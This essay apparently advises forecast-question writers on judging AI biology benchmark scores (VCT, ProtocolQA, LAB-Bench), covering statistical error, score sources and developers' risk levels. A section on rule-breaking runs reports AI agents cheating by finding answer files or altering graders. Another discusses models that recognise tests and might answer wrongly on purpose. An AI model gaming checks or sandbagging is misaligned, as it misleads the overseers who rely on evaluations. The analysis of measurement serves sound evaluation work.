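Adding "open-ended" to the criterion still leaves some ambiguity. xAI reports 87.0% for Grok 4.5 on its own version of ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which asks for the most important mistake in a protocol. That is almost twice the score of GPT-5.3 Codex. Grok 4.5 may well be better, but xAI and OpenAI may also have used different questions or graded the answers differently. xAI gives no expert score for its version, so comparing 87.0% with the 54% baseline requires assuming that both came from the same test. A criterion based on an open-ended test should identify the grader,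 whether a person or another AI model, and the grading instructions.

The answer format can also change which of two models scores higher. Grok 4.6 scored lower than Grok 4.5 on the open-ended test (79.6% versus 87.0%) but higher on SpaceXAI's selection of practical multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench (80.7% versus 71.1%). That selection also covers DNA sequences and cloning, so the two tests differ in subject as well as format.

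A similar reversal appears in the Grok 4.1 card, which includes BioLP-Bench, a test of finding and correcting mistakes in protocols. An AI model grades the answers.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| BioLP-Bench, graded by a model | 47% | 37% | 38% |

If the criterion were "matches experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols", Grok 4 would pass only on BioLP-Bench and Grok 4.1 only on ProtocolQA. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

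### How much of a score is chance

A test score depends partly on chance. A model's answers vary from run to run, and the test could have included different questions, some of which would have suited the model better.

For a single run, the usual formula for the standard error covers both. It is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. At 44% correct, the standard error is the 2.8 percentage points mentioned earlier for 322 questions and 4.9 for 101. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so for a text-only score of 44% on 101 questions, it runs from about 34% to 54%.

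We can separate the two kinds of chance using the model from the section on attempts. It solves half the questions with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.1, so its average score is 45%. In a single run, each easy question adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the variance of the number of correct answers, and each hard one adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, for an average of 0.125. On 322 questions, the score therefore varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(0.125/322), or about 2.0 percentage points. On 101 questions of the same kind, the standard deviation would be about 3.5 points.

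This variation is enough to explain Grok 4's drop from 60% to 55%. If xAI ran the text-only questions once for each score and Grok 4 was about as variable as the model in the example, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. But xAI may also have used different questions the second time.

Because of this variation, counting only the best of several runs biases the score upward. If the results are independent and normally distributed, the highest of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On 322 questions, that adds about 3 points, which gives the best run of about 48% mentioned earlier. On 101 questions, it would add 5.4 points. This model has only about a 6% chance of reaching a 48% milestone in a single run, but a nearly even chance if the best of ten runs counts.

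Anthropic's choice of the highest score across snapshots can cause the same bias. If five snapshots were equally good and Anthropic ran each once on 322 questions, the best score would on average be about 2.3 points too high. The actual bias is probably smaller, because Anthropic calls its VCT result a mean, which suggests several runs, and because some snapshots may be better than others. Anthropic wanted to estimate the most its model could do, and for that purpose an estimate that is slightly too high is safer than one that is too low. A forecast question that compares companies should not compare one company's maximum with another's average.

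### Setting the threshold

The simplest rule is to average a fixed number of complete runs. Averaging ten runs of the example model reduces the run-to-run error from 2.0 to 0.6 points. If the milestone is 50%, a model with a long-run average of 49% would pass about 31% of the time with one run but only about 5% with the average of ten.

Averaging runs does much less to reduce the error from the choice of test questions. For the example model, ten runs reduce the combined standard error from 2.8 to about 2.0 points, and further runs would hardly help. Whether the remaining error matters depends on what is being forecast. If the forecast is whether a model will score 50% on these 322 questions, the test questions are fixed and only the run-to-run error counts. If the forecast is whether a model troubleshoots virology better than experts do, the 322 questions are a sample of a much larger field,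 so the error from choosing them counts too.

A writer who wants stronger evidence can require the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed the milestone. With a milestone of 50% and a one-sided 95% bound that reflects the choice of questions, a model would need to score about 54.6% on the full VCT, or about 58% if the forecast uses the text-only subset. This makes a false yes less likely, but it can delay resolution until a better model comes out.

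Confidence bounds also cause disputes when a tester doesn't explain its margin of error, such as the ±0.3 points that SecureBio gives for GPT-5.5's 52.0%. If that is a standard error, it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which alone would add more than 2 points. One resolver might subtract 1.645 × 0.3 and get a lower bound of 51.5%, which clears a 50% milestone. Another might include the uncertainty from the choice of questions and get roughly 47.5%, which doesn't.

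For a question about a named test, the average itself is therefore the better trigger. It gives an earlier warning than a confidence bound, and anyone can check it. A cautious writer can simply set the milestone a few points higher. The wording could be:

> The score is the mean of ten runs on all 322 VCT questions, in the multiple-select format, with no credit for partly correct answers. The forecast question resolves as yes if the mean, rounded to one decimal place, is at least 50.0%.

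For a comparison with experts, a confidence bound makes more sense, because the human average is uncertain too. The tester should calculate the difference between the model and each expert on the questions they both answered, then put the interval around the average difference. Comparing the model's overall percentage with the experts' would mix differences in ability with differences in the questions they answered.

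The criterion should also use the published number, not the developer's description of it. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI writes that the model does worse than humans on a test of DNA cloning problems, but the card's table gives 67% for the model and 60% for humans. The sentence was true of Grok 4.1, which scored 46%, so xAI may have carried it over. Anthropic made a similar mistake with Opus 4.5, describing its score of 0.845 on a long virology task as exceeding an earlier model's 0.89.

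### Corrected tests

If a question stays open for years, the test it names may be revised before the question is resolved. The VCT could be revised because some answers in its key are disputed, and BixBench already has a corrected version.

Correcting a few questions can move a score past a milestone. Suppose a model gets 142 of the 322 VCT questions right (44.1%), and reviewers then find mistakes in ten of the questions it was marked wrong on. If they delete those questions, its score rises to 45.5% (142 of 312). If they keep them and accept the model's answers, it rises to 47.2% (152 of 322). Experts whose answers matched the old key would lose credit, so the human baseline has to change as well.

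The way reviewers look for mistakes in the answer key can also favour AI. If they examine only the questions on which leading models disagree with the key, they will find errors that lowered the models' scores but miss cases where a model and the key are both wrong. Reviewers should also check a random sample of answers marked correct.

Changes to the grading can have much larger effects. xAI's cards give an example from outside biology, MASK, which tests whether a model will lie under pressure. Grok 4.1 Thinking had a dishonesty rate of 49%. Grok 4.5 had a rate of 0.67% on MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The newer model may well be more honest, but xAI would have to score the same model both ways to show how much of the drop came from the new grading. xAI was clearer about another correction. When it discovered that it had run an earlier refusal test only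 in English, it published new multilingual results and warned that they were not comparable with the old ones.

The safest rule is to use the version of the test that exists when the forecast question opens. If the test's makers later publish a corrected version, the resolver can use it only if the makers have rescored the human baseline and the tester rescores the model's original answers with the new key. Running the model again would add chance variation. If the makers replace many test questions instead of correcting a few, the result is a new test and should not be used to resolve the forecast question.

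### Runs that break the rules

An AI agent can sometimes cheat by passing a task without doing it, for example by finding the answer file or changing the program that grades its work. In a June 2026 post, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR does not consider these figures robust. A forecast question with a milestone of 40 hours would resolve as no on the first figure and as yes on the other two.

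The treatment of cheating matters a lot. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a set of computer-based biology tasks, passing 40 honestly, failing 30 honestly and cheating on the other 30.

| Treatment of the 30 runs with cheating | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Leave them out | 40 of 70, or 57% |
| Count them as successes | 70 of 100, or 70% |

Counting cheating as success is hard to defend for a biology question, because someone who needs a working DNA design gains nothing from an agent that altered the grading program. Leaving out the runs in which the agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. This overestimates its ability if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. Counting those runs as failures can underestimate its ability, since an agent may cheat on a task it could have solved.

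The best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat every affected task, including attempts that failed without cheating. If the tester can't do this, the criterion should count cheating as failure and require the tester to publish the other two scores. A writer who wants an early warning might prefer to leave out the runs with cheating and accept more false alarms. The writer has to choose before the results are known, because afterwards each side will know which treatment favours it.

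The criterion also needs to define cheating. Reading the answer key, altering the grader and using a forbidden tool should count as cheating. Using an unexpected method that the instructions allowed should not, even if the test's designers dislike it. Mistakes by the tester need a separate rule. GPT-6 Astra did not cheat when Epoch AI's pricing error let it overspend on the Erdős problems, but a score obtained with a larger budget than the criterion allows still can't count toward resolution. These rules matter most for long tasks in which an agent can run code and open files, because it has little opportunity to cheat on a single-answer test such as the VCT if web search is off.

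## Choosing whose score counts

OpenAI and SecureBio both published VCT scores for o3 in April 2025. OpenAI, which built the model, reported 59%, while SecureBio, which did not, reported 43.8%. A forecast question with a milestone of 50% would have resolved as yes on the developer-reported score and as no on the independent score.

### Why o3 had two scores

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) attributes most of the gap to the answer format. OpenAI asked o3 to pick the one correct answer to each question, while SecureBio used the much harder multiple-select format. OpenAI released its results on 16 April, before SecureBio had published its recommended format. OpenAI also used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions.

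The easier format also hid o3's improvement over o1, an older OpenAI model. o1 scored 59% on OpenAI's version, the same as o3, but only 35% on SecureBio's. Guessing may explain part of the higher scores on OpenAI's version. If each question had four options, a model that knew 44% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 58%, close to o3's result. But a model that knew 35% would score only 51%, so guessing can't explain all of o1's 59%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have been near their ceiling.

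This gap gives little reason to distrust OpenAI, which stated the format it used. A criterion that required the multiple-select format on all 322 questions would have excluded the 59% result, whoever measured it. When everyone runs the same test, the choice of source matters because sources can differ in which version of the model the tester had, how well the tester elicited its abilities, and whether anyone published the result.

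### What each kind of source can see

| Source | Unreleased models | Versions without refusals | Private questions | What it usually publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's system card | Yes | Yes, if the developer makes one | Its own and any it licenses | A score for each test, with some of the conditions |
| Outside evaluator working with the developer | If the developer gives access | Sometimes | Its own | Scores and methods, often around the launch |
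| Government institute | If the developer gives access | Sometimes | Its own | General findings, sometimes with scores |
| Academic paper | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Detailed methods, often months later |
| Public leaderboard | Rarely | Rarely | Only if the test's maker runs it | A ranking, sometimes copied from developers |

A developer's document can contain an independent score, as OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 does when it includes a VCT score of 53.5% that SecureBio measured. A third-party leaderboard can also repeat a developer's own score. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* leaderboard lists only one model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, with 61%, the same figure xAI reported for the text-only questions. TakeoverBench had gone four months without an update when it showed Claude Opus 4.5 in first place.

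SecureBio's own leaderboard is more useful than different companies' system cards because its scores are easier to compare. SecureBio runs models from nine companies through one standard process with identical settings.

Academic papers are better for checking a test than for establishing when AI gained a capability, because the models they test are often out of date. The 2026 study of novices by Zhang and colleagues, for example, used models such as o3, which was about a year old by then. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits the academic literature for this problem, measuring how far each tested model was behind the best one available.

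A criterion that requires an independent score has to define "independent". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results, sorts scores into first-party, third-party and collaborative. SecureBio's tests of OpenAI models could count as either third-party or collaborative, because OpenAI supplied the models and suggested ways to get the best performance from them, while SecureBio chose the methods. A practical definition would require an organisation other than the developer to choose the methods, run the test and control the published analysis.

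The same proposal treats a result as multi-party when more than one record reports it. Read literally, that definition would count xAI's two different scores for Grok 4 as multi-party. A criterion that requires confirmation should therefore require the second report to come from a different organisation.

### Errors in both directions

Developers want high scores on tests of useful science, but a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge can oblige them to add costly safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 reports the two kinds of test separately. On one of the useful-science tests, which covers laboratory work, it reports a score of 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The test uses proprietary data, so outsiders can't check whether the improvement is as large as OpenAI claims.

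There is little evidence that developers inflate raw biology scores to advertise their models, but flattering comparisons are easier to find. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that all the models it tested beat the expert average of 22.1% on 350 virology questions. SecureBio measured that average on its own 322-question test, in the harder multiple-select format, while OpenAI's card lists its test only as multiple-choice. If OpenAI used the easier format, the models had an advantage over the experts. GPT-5.5 still beat the expert average when SecureBio tested it, scoring 52.0%, so this looks more like careless reporting than an attempt to mislead.

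Ho and Berg worry more about the opposite error. They argue that developers may have an incentive to under-report biological capabilities or test them poorly, because a worrying result means extra safety work. The best-documented case is from 2024, when OpenAI concluded that its model o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices create biological weapons. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, concluding that it could would have prevented an immediate release.

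A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compared that conclusion with the results of OpenAI's three main tests. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI's chart showed 74.5% for a near-final version of the model, and a note gave 81% for the final one. OpenAI left out the human experts' score, which was about 79% using Google. It also gave no expert score for the test of practical knowledge, on which the near-final version scored 69.1%. The model was clearly behind the experts only on DNA cloning, where it scored 39.4% and they scored 60% using specialised software that it lacked.

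The software may not have mattered much, since US government testers later gave o1-preview such tools and found no clear effect on that test. The post makes a strong case that the scores did not support OpenAI's conclusion, but it does not show why OpenAI reached it. OpenAI also published the numbers that let an outsider object. OpenAI's interpretation would not have affected a forecast question that relied on the final model's ProtocolQA score.

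Companies also sometimes err towards caution. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the risk, although it had not established that the model was dangerous. Companies should also have less incentive to under-report once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its "High" danger level in biology, so a few more points on the VCT would have made little difference to the company unless they suggested that the model had reached the next level.

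Outside testers can underestimate a model because they have too little time with it. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, during which three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. It scored 53.2% on World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.5's score as 59.7% when it summarised SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6. The model had refused 4.9% of the questions the first time, which could explain at most about 3 of the 6.5 points. The rest could come from changes to the model before its release, different settings or better elicitation. This is moderate evidence that an early independent score can be too low, but it doesn't show that the short access was the cause.

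A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 examines the task and the testing environment to judge the user's intent, and refuses if it finds signs of a harmful purpose. Testers can count those refusals. Deliberate wrong answers would be harder to catch, because the low score would look like a lack of knowledge. Nobody seems to have documented a model deliberately answering wrongly on the VCT, so for now the possibility is a weak reason to reject a particular score. Comparing the launch version with a helpful-only version may reveal it, but only if the helpful-only version doesn't underperform as well.

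Even when refusals are visible, which model ranks first can depend on how they are scored. In *We can detect new pathogens in days*, LatchBio tested 22 combinations of model and scaffold on computer-based biology problems. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leads with 50.3% when refusals are left out, but Grok 4.6 in xAI's Grok Build leads with 44.1% when they count as failures, so Anthropic and xAI could each cite the same independent evaluation to claim first place.

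### What readers of system cards can't check

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk testing of eight AI companies in June 2025. The three tests they found most often were the VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. All three have published methods, although the VCT's questions are private. For tests other than such benchmarks, Ho and Berg could learn so little about the companies' methods that they had to take the results on trust.

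Ho and Berg were especially puzzled by Anthropic's threshold for a test of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. That score is impossible if the scale ends at 100%, but Anthropic published neither the scale's range nor the grading rubric. Anthropic did state a threshold for each test, whereas OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear ones. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had tested for biological risk.

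Readers also can't tell how one company's model would do on another company's private test. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. A model with fewer published tests has fewer chances to meet a forecast question's criteria, even if it is just as capable.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) responds to this lack of detail with a reporting standard of 28 criteria. Reed and colleagues used it to assess the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For seven criteria, no card met even the minimum. None gave an example question or a full account of the elicitation, and none stated what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The assessment required some judgement, so Reed and colleagues invited the companies to dispute it before finalising the findings.

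Developers have given partial answers to such complaints. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI says it withholds sensitive details and admits that its assessments depend on assumptions that are hard to test. Anthropic says that participants in its planning trials had up to two days, that some used Claude without safeguards, and that biodefence experts graded the plans. It calls such written trials imperfect stand-ins for real attacks.

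Developers can reasonably keep the questions and the rubric secret, but secrecy can't justify withholding the range of the scale. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers share sensitive details with an outside body that can confirm publicly whether the testing was sound. A resolver could rely on that confirmation without seeing the details.

OpenAI's 2026 cards address some of these complaints. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives thresholds for several tests and, on the practical-knowledge test, reports a second score in which every refusal counts as a success. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI partly bases two thresholds on a survey of 20 independent experts. It lowered the threshold on a protein test from 50% to 30% and raised the one on a DNA design test from 80% to 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and 13.7% respectively, so the changes did not affect the outcome. They could affect the outcome for a later model,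 so a forecast question should give the percentage itself instead of referring to "OpenAI's threshold".

The cards still require careful reading. OpenAI's chart for the practical-knowledge test shows GPT-5.5 below the expert baseline of 80%. The text below the chart adds that GPT-5.5 Pro, which is not in the chart, scored 81.67%. That is 49 of 60 questions correct, one more than the experts' 48. A resolver who looked only at the chart would wrongly conclude that no OpenAI model had beaten the experts.

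OpenAI calls its results a lower bound in the GPT-5.5 card, as in the Astra card, but in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 it says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. Maximum effort gives the best result among the effort settings, but another tester might get a better one with a different scaffold. A resolver should therefore not treat a developer's score as the most a model can do.

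More detailed cards help readers judge a test, but they don't prove that the developer ran it as described. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no vendor yet offers evaluation reports with cryptographic proof that the results are genuine. Outsiders who want to check a score have to run the test themselves.

### How SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute test models

SecureBio asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one they will launch, and for a "helpful-only" version without safety training or filters. It doesn't always get both. For example, it had a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of GPT-5.5. If SecureBio thinks its access was inadequate, its rules require it to say so in the public report.

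SecureBio also has financial ties to the industry. It charges some companies for the cost of assessments, and *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that it licenses its tests to several leading developers. Its rules forbid funding that depends on the results. Developers can see a report before publication and identify confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. These rules reduce the pressure to please a client, although a developer unhappy with its results could still refuse access next time.

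SecureBio also guards against a model having seen the test. It keeps some tasks secret and compares the model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. It gives companies only summary results, so that they can't improve their models on particular questions, and forbids them to train on its tests. A developer that runs a licensed copy of the VCT can't check its score against the secret tasks, which is a good reason to prefer SecureBio's own score when both exist.

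SecureBio's policy is to publish its assessment alongside the developer's report when it can do so safely. The delay in publishing is then mostly the time between the test and the launch. But the version SecureBio tested may differ from the released version. It planned to test GPT-5.5 again after release for this reason, so the criterion should state whether a pre-release score is final.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body with about 100 staff drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It tests leading models before and after release, as the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains, and shares its findings with developers to help them strengthen their safeguards.

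For biology, UK AISI uses a private set of questions on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with a doctorate in biology average 40–50%. In 2024 the institute first tested a model that scored higher, but its summary doesn't name the model. UK AISI's first public analysis of such trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covers two years of testing that began in November 2023, so it came out about one to two years after that result. A forecast question that depended on this test could have stayed open long after government testers knew the answer.

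The institute also studies what people achieve with AI. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible virology protocols as those with only the internet. The Active Site trial found no measurable benefit from AI, but it counted completed laboratory tasks rather than written protocols, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

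Government testers can publish faster. UK AISI and its American counterpart released a joint report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's launch. But a quick report may still lack the number a resolver needs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.5's biological abilities before launch, using a near-final version and one with fewer refusals. OpenAI's system card gives the result in one sentence, which says the testing did not indicate a broad increase over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. The same card gives UK AISI's cybersecurity scores to one decimal place, so the biology score was probably left out deliberately to protect sensitive information.

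Outside testers may get better access in future. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety claims, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving evaluators who work inside a company the same access as its own staff doing similar work. Such access would reduce the risk of under-elicitation, but it would help resolve forecasts only if the evaluators could publish a score or at least confirm that a model had passed.

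### Three rules for accepting a score

A criterion can accept a developer's score immediately, require an independent tester to confirm it, or accept it provisionally and reject it only if an independent tester contradicts it within a set period. Invented numbers illustrate how switching between these rules can reduce one kind of error while increasing another.

Suppose developers publish passing scores for 100 models, of which 80 would pass under the criterion's conditions and 20 would not. Outside testers examine 60% of each group within 90 days. Among the models they examine, they catch every false pass but, because of under-elicitation, wrongly fail one in ten of those that should pass.

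| Rule | False yes | False no | Delay after the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the developer's score | 20 | 0 | None |
| Require confirmation within 90 days | 0 | 37 | Up to 90 days |
| Accept unless contradicted within 90 days | 8 | 5 | 90 days until the answer is final |

Of the 37 false negatives under the confirmation rule, 32 are good models that nobody tested in time. A longer deadline would let outsiders confirm some of them but delay the answer further. Provisional acceptance produces the fewest errors in this example, 13 in total, but its advantage depends on how many models outsiders test. If they tested only 20%, it would produce 16 false passes, nearly as many as accepting every developer's score.

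A developer could exploit provisional acceptance by refusing access to anyone who might dispute its score. The criterion should count a developer's score only if at least one qualified outside tester can use the same version of the model during the 90 days. This would exclude some internal models, so a writer who wants the earliest possible warning may prefer to accept developers' scores and put up with more false alarms.

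Under any of the rules, a passing independent score should be enough to resolve a question, even if the developer hasn't published one. If only developers' scores counted, a company could keep the question open by staying silent about a dangerous capability.

The criterion also has to define when an independent score contradicts the developer's. If the milestone is 50%, a developer might report 50.4% and SecureBio 49.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. For the example model in the previous section, an average of ten runs has a run-to-run error of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two such averages has an error of about 0.85 points. A gap of less than roughly 1.7 points is therefore within the usual 95% range, and a writer could round this threshold up to 2 points. An independent score that used another answer format or counted refusals differently should not count as a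 contradiction, however large the gap.

For most questions about whether a capability exists, provisional acceptance is the best compromise. Confirmation is worth the wait if a yes would trigger something expensive or hard to reverse, such as a new legal requirement. The wording for provisional acceptance could be:

A developer's passing score counts if the test met the conditions above and a qualified outside tester can use the same version of the model for 90 days after publication. The forecast question then resolves as yes, dated to the developer's publication, unless an independent organisation publishes a failing score within those 90 days that meets the same conditions and is at least 2 points lower than the developer's. A passing score from an independent organisation under the same conditions resolves the question as yes immediately.

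## Using a developer's own risk classification as the trigger

A question writer can avoid most of the choices about tools, attempts and scoring by asking whether the developer will declare that a model has reached a named danger level. OpenAI and Anthropic define such levels in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and also during development for one at the "Critical" level.

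A declaration is a single public event, so nobody has to argue about scaffolds or answer formats. The developer can also use evidence that outsiders rarely have, such as tests of internal and helpful-only models. The declaration matters more than any score to someone who wants to know when a company will tighten its safeguards.

The drawback is that the company controls the definition, the test and the timing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes itself as a "living document" and its thresholds as speculative. Under the 2025 version, a group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A high score doesn't bind the group, which can ask for more research first. Forecasters therefore have to predict the company's behaviour as well as its models' capabilities. In a survey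 about AI progress in 2025, some forecasters thought OpenAI would avoid reporting higher danger levels. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says this may partly explain why they underestimated the biological danger level.

A question that depends on a developer's risk classification should resolve on the developer's own document, because press reports can confuse the levels. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some models to reach its "highest risk tier", but OpenAI expected them to reach High, which is one level below Critical, the highest tier.

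### How OpenAI's levels changed

The 2023 framework treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as one category. OpenAI planned to test each model with and without safeguards and to publish the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores on a scorecard. The 15 April 2025 version changed both the category and the levels.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | CBRN | Biological and Chemical |
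| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| High | Helps an expert develop a novel threat, or helps anyone with basic training create a CBRN threat | Helps novices with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, helps anyone at all create a known one, or completes the whole process without people | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without people |

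OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research. It also dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had not affected its decisions. A model that helped experts develop a weak novel threat, but didn't help novices, would have been rated High in 2023 and might have no level in 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, says it is unclear what capability the new High level for biology and chemistry describes.

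### The question about a High score on CBRN

The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Its organisers also posted the survey questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. One of these questions, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), asked whether OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 that a system had "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN".

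In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks with a browser and other tools, and, as a precaution, treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI took the same precaution in the *GPT-5 System Card* for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, although it said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These were clearly AI systems, and OpenAI clearly published the designations before the deadline. The disagreement is about the last few words of the question.

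The 2023 definition of High required help with "a CBRN threat", so help with a biological threat alone would be enough. This favours resolving the question as yes. However, OpenAI no longer had a CBRN category in the framework, and the new definition compares a model with the tools of 2021, while the old one specified no year. A model could therefore improve greatly on the tools of 2021 but add little to what other chatbots already offered in 2025. This difference would change the answer only for a model near the threshold.

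OpenAI has also stopped using the label **"pre-mitigation"**, but it kept the idea. Its 2025 framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the strongest settings and with the best available scaffolds. A High designation therefore still describes what the model could do without its safeguards, so this part of the question's wording also supports a yes resolution.

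The case for a no is much stronger if the wording is **"score of High"**. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI can formally find that a model has crossed a threshold, but it will start work on safeguards before any such finding if a model seems likely to cross one. "Having a score of High" sounds like the formal finding, whereas OpenAI announced only how it would treat the model. The counterargument is that a score is whatever the scorer assigns, even when the scorer is unsure, just as a teacher who can't decide between a pass and a fail can still give a pass.

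One could also argue for annulling the question, because it depended on a scorecard that OpenAI had replaced more than eight months before the deadline. Resolving it as "no" could give the false impression that OpenAI had kept scoring its models on CBRN and found them all below High.

The choice affects forecasters' scores. The median forecast in the survey was 30%. The Brier score squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so that forecast receives a penalty of 0.49 if the answer is yes and 0.09 if it is no. It receives no penalty if the organisers annul the question.

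Resolving the question as yes best fits the survey's purpose, because the organisers used OpenAI's risk levels as a sign of growing risk, and OpenAI did start to apply its rules for the High level. But a resolver bound by the exact wording would have good grounds to annul the question, or even to resolve it as no.

### The survey's answer and Metaculus' silence

On 8 May 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked CBRN differently. The organisers later changed their minds, and Epoch AI's review of the results, written with the two groups behind the survey, gives the final answer as yes. The review marks a similar question about persuasion as not applicable because OpenAI had removed that category.

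The main text of the review doesn't explain the reversal. It quotes the 2023 definition of High and says that GPT-5.2, a later model, seems to have met it. But the question was about what OpenAI reported, not what its models could do. The claim about GPT-5.2 is also open to doubt. The Active Site trial found no measurable benefit for novices in the laboratory, although it tested older models.

Metaculus had scheduled its resolution for 1 January 2026. In July 2025, nine forecasters put the chance of a yes at 40%. A year later, the Metaculus page showed a forecast of 10% and no resolution. Metaculus apparently hadn't resolved the question, although the survey resolved it as yes.

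The fall to 10% could mean that forecasters expected precautionary designations not to count, but so few people took part that it is weak evidence. It is also unclear why the CBRN question has not been resolved. Metaculus resolved the survey's questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy as yes, but those were easy because OpenAI had reported that Deep Research and o3-mini had reached the required levels before it changed the framework. The moderators may have found the CBRN question too hard to resolve, or may simply have neglected it. In another Metaculus community, a cybersecurity question with the same wording was still open at 90% in June 2026, although the survey's version had already resolved as yes.

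In the organisers' own summary, Binksmith and colleagues write that o1-preview, the survey's baseline model, had scored Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity. Epoch AI gives the reverse, which fits the questions better, since the survey asked whether cybersecurity would rise to Medium. Anyone who relied on the summary might wrongly think that a Medium score on CBRN was enough for a yes.

### Four statements that sound alike

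Developers describe a model's danger level in at least four ways, and a criterion that doesn't distinguish them invites the same dispute.

| Statement | What the developer claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Reached" | The model has the capability | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 and its level CB-1 |
| "Treated as reached" | The company will apply the rules for that level | OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 |
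| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence doesn't show that the model is below the level | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 and its level CBRN-3 |
| "Safeguards activated" | The protections are in place | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 and its ASL-3 protections |

A company can say it "cannot rule out" a capability that its model probably lacks. Suppose a company rules out a level only when it puts the chance that the model has reached it below 5%, and reports the level as reached only when it puts that chance above 90%. It would have to say "cannot rule out" about a model with a 10% chance. These percentages are invented, and neither company is known to use such cut-offs, but any cautious rule leaves a wide range of probabilities in which a company can neither rule out the level nor report it as reached.

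The middle two statements often apply to the same model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A question that accepts "treated as reached" from OpenAI will therefore often resolve on the same kind of evidence that led Anthropic to say "cannot rule out".

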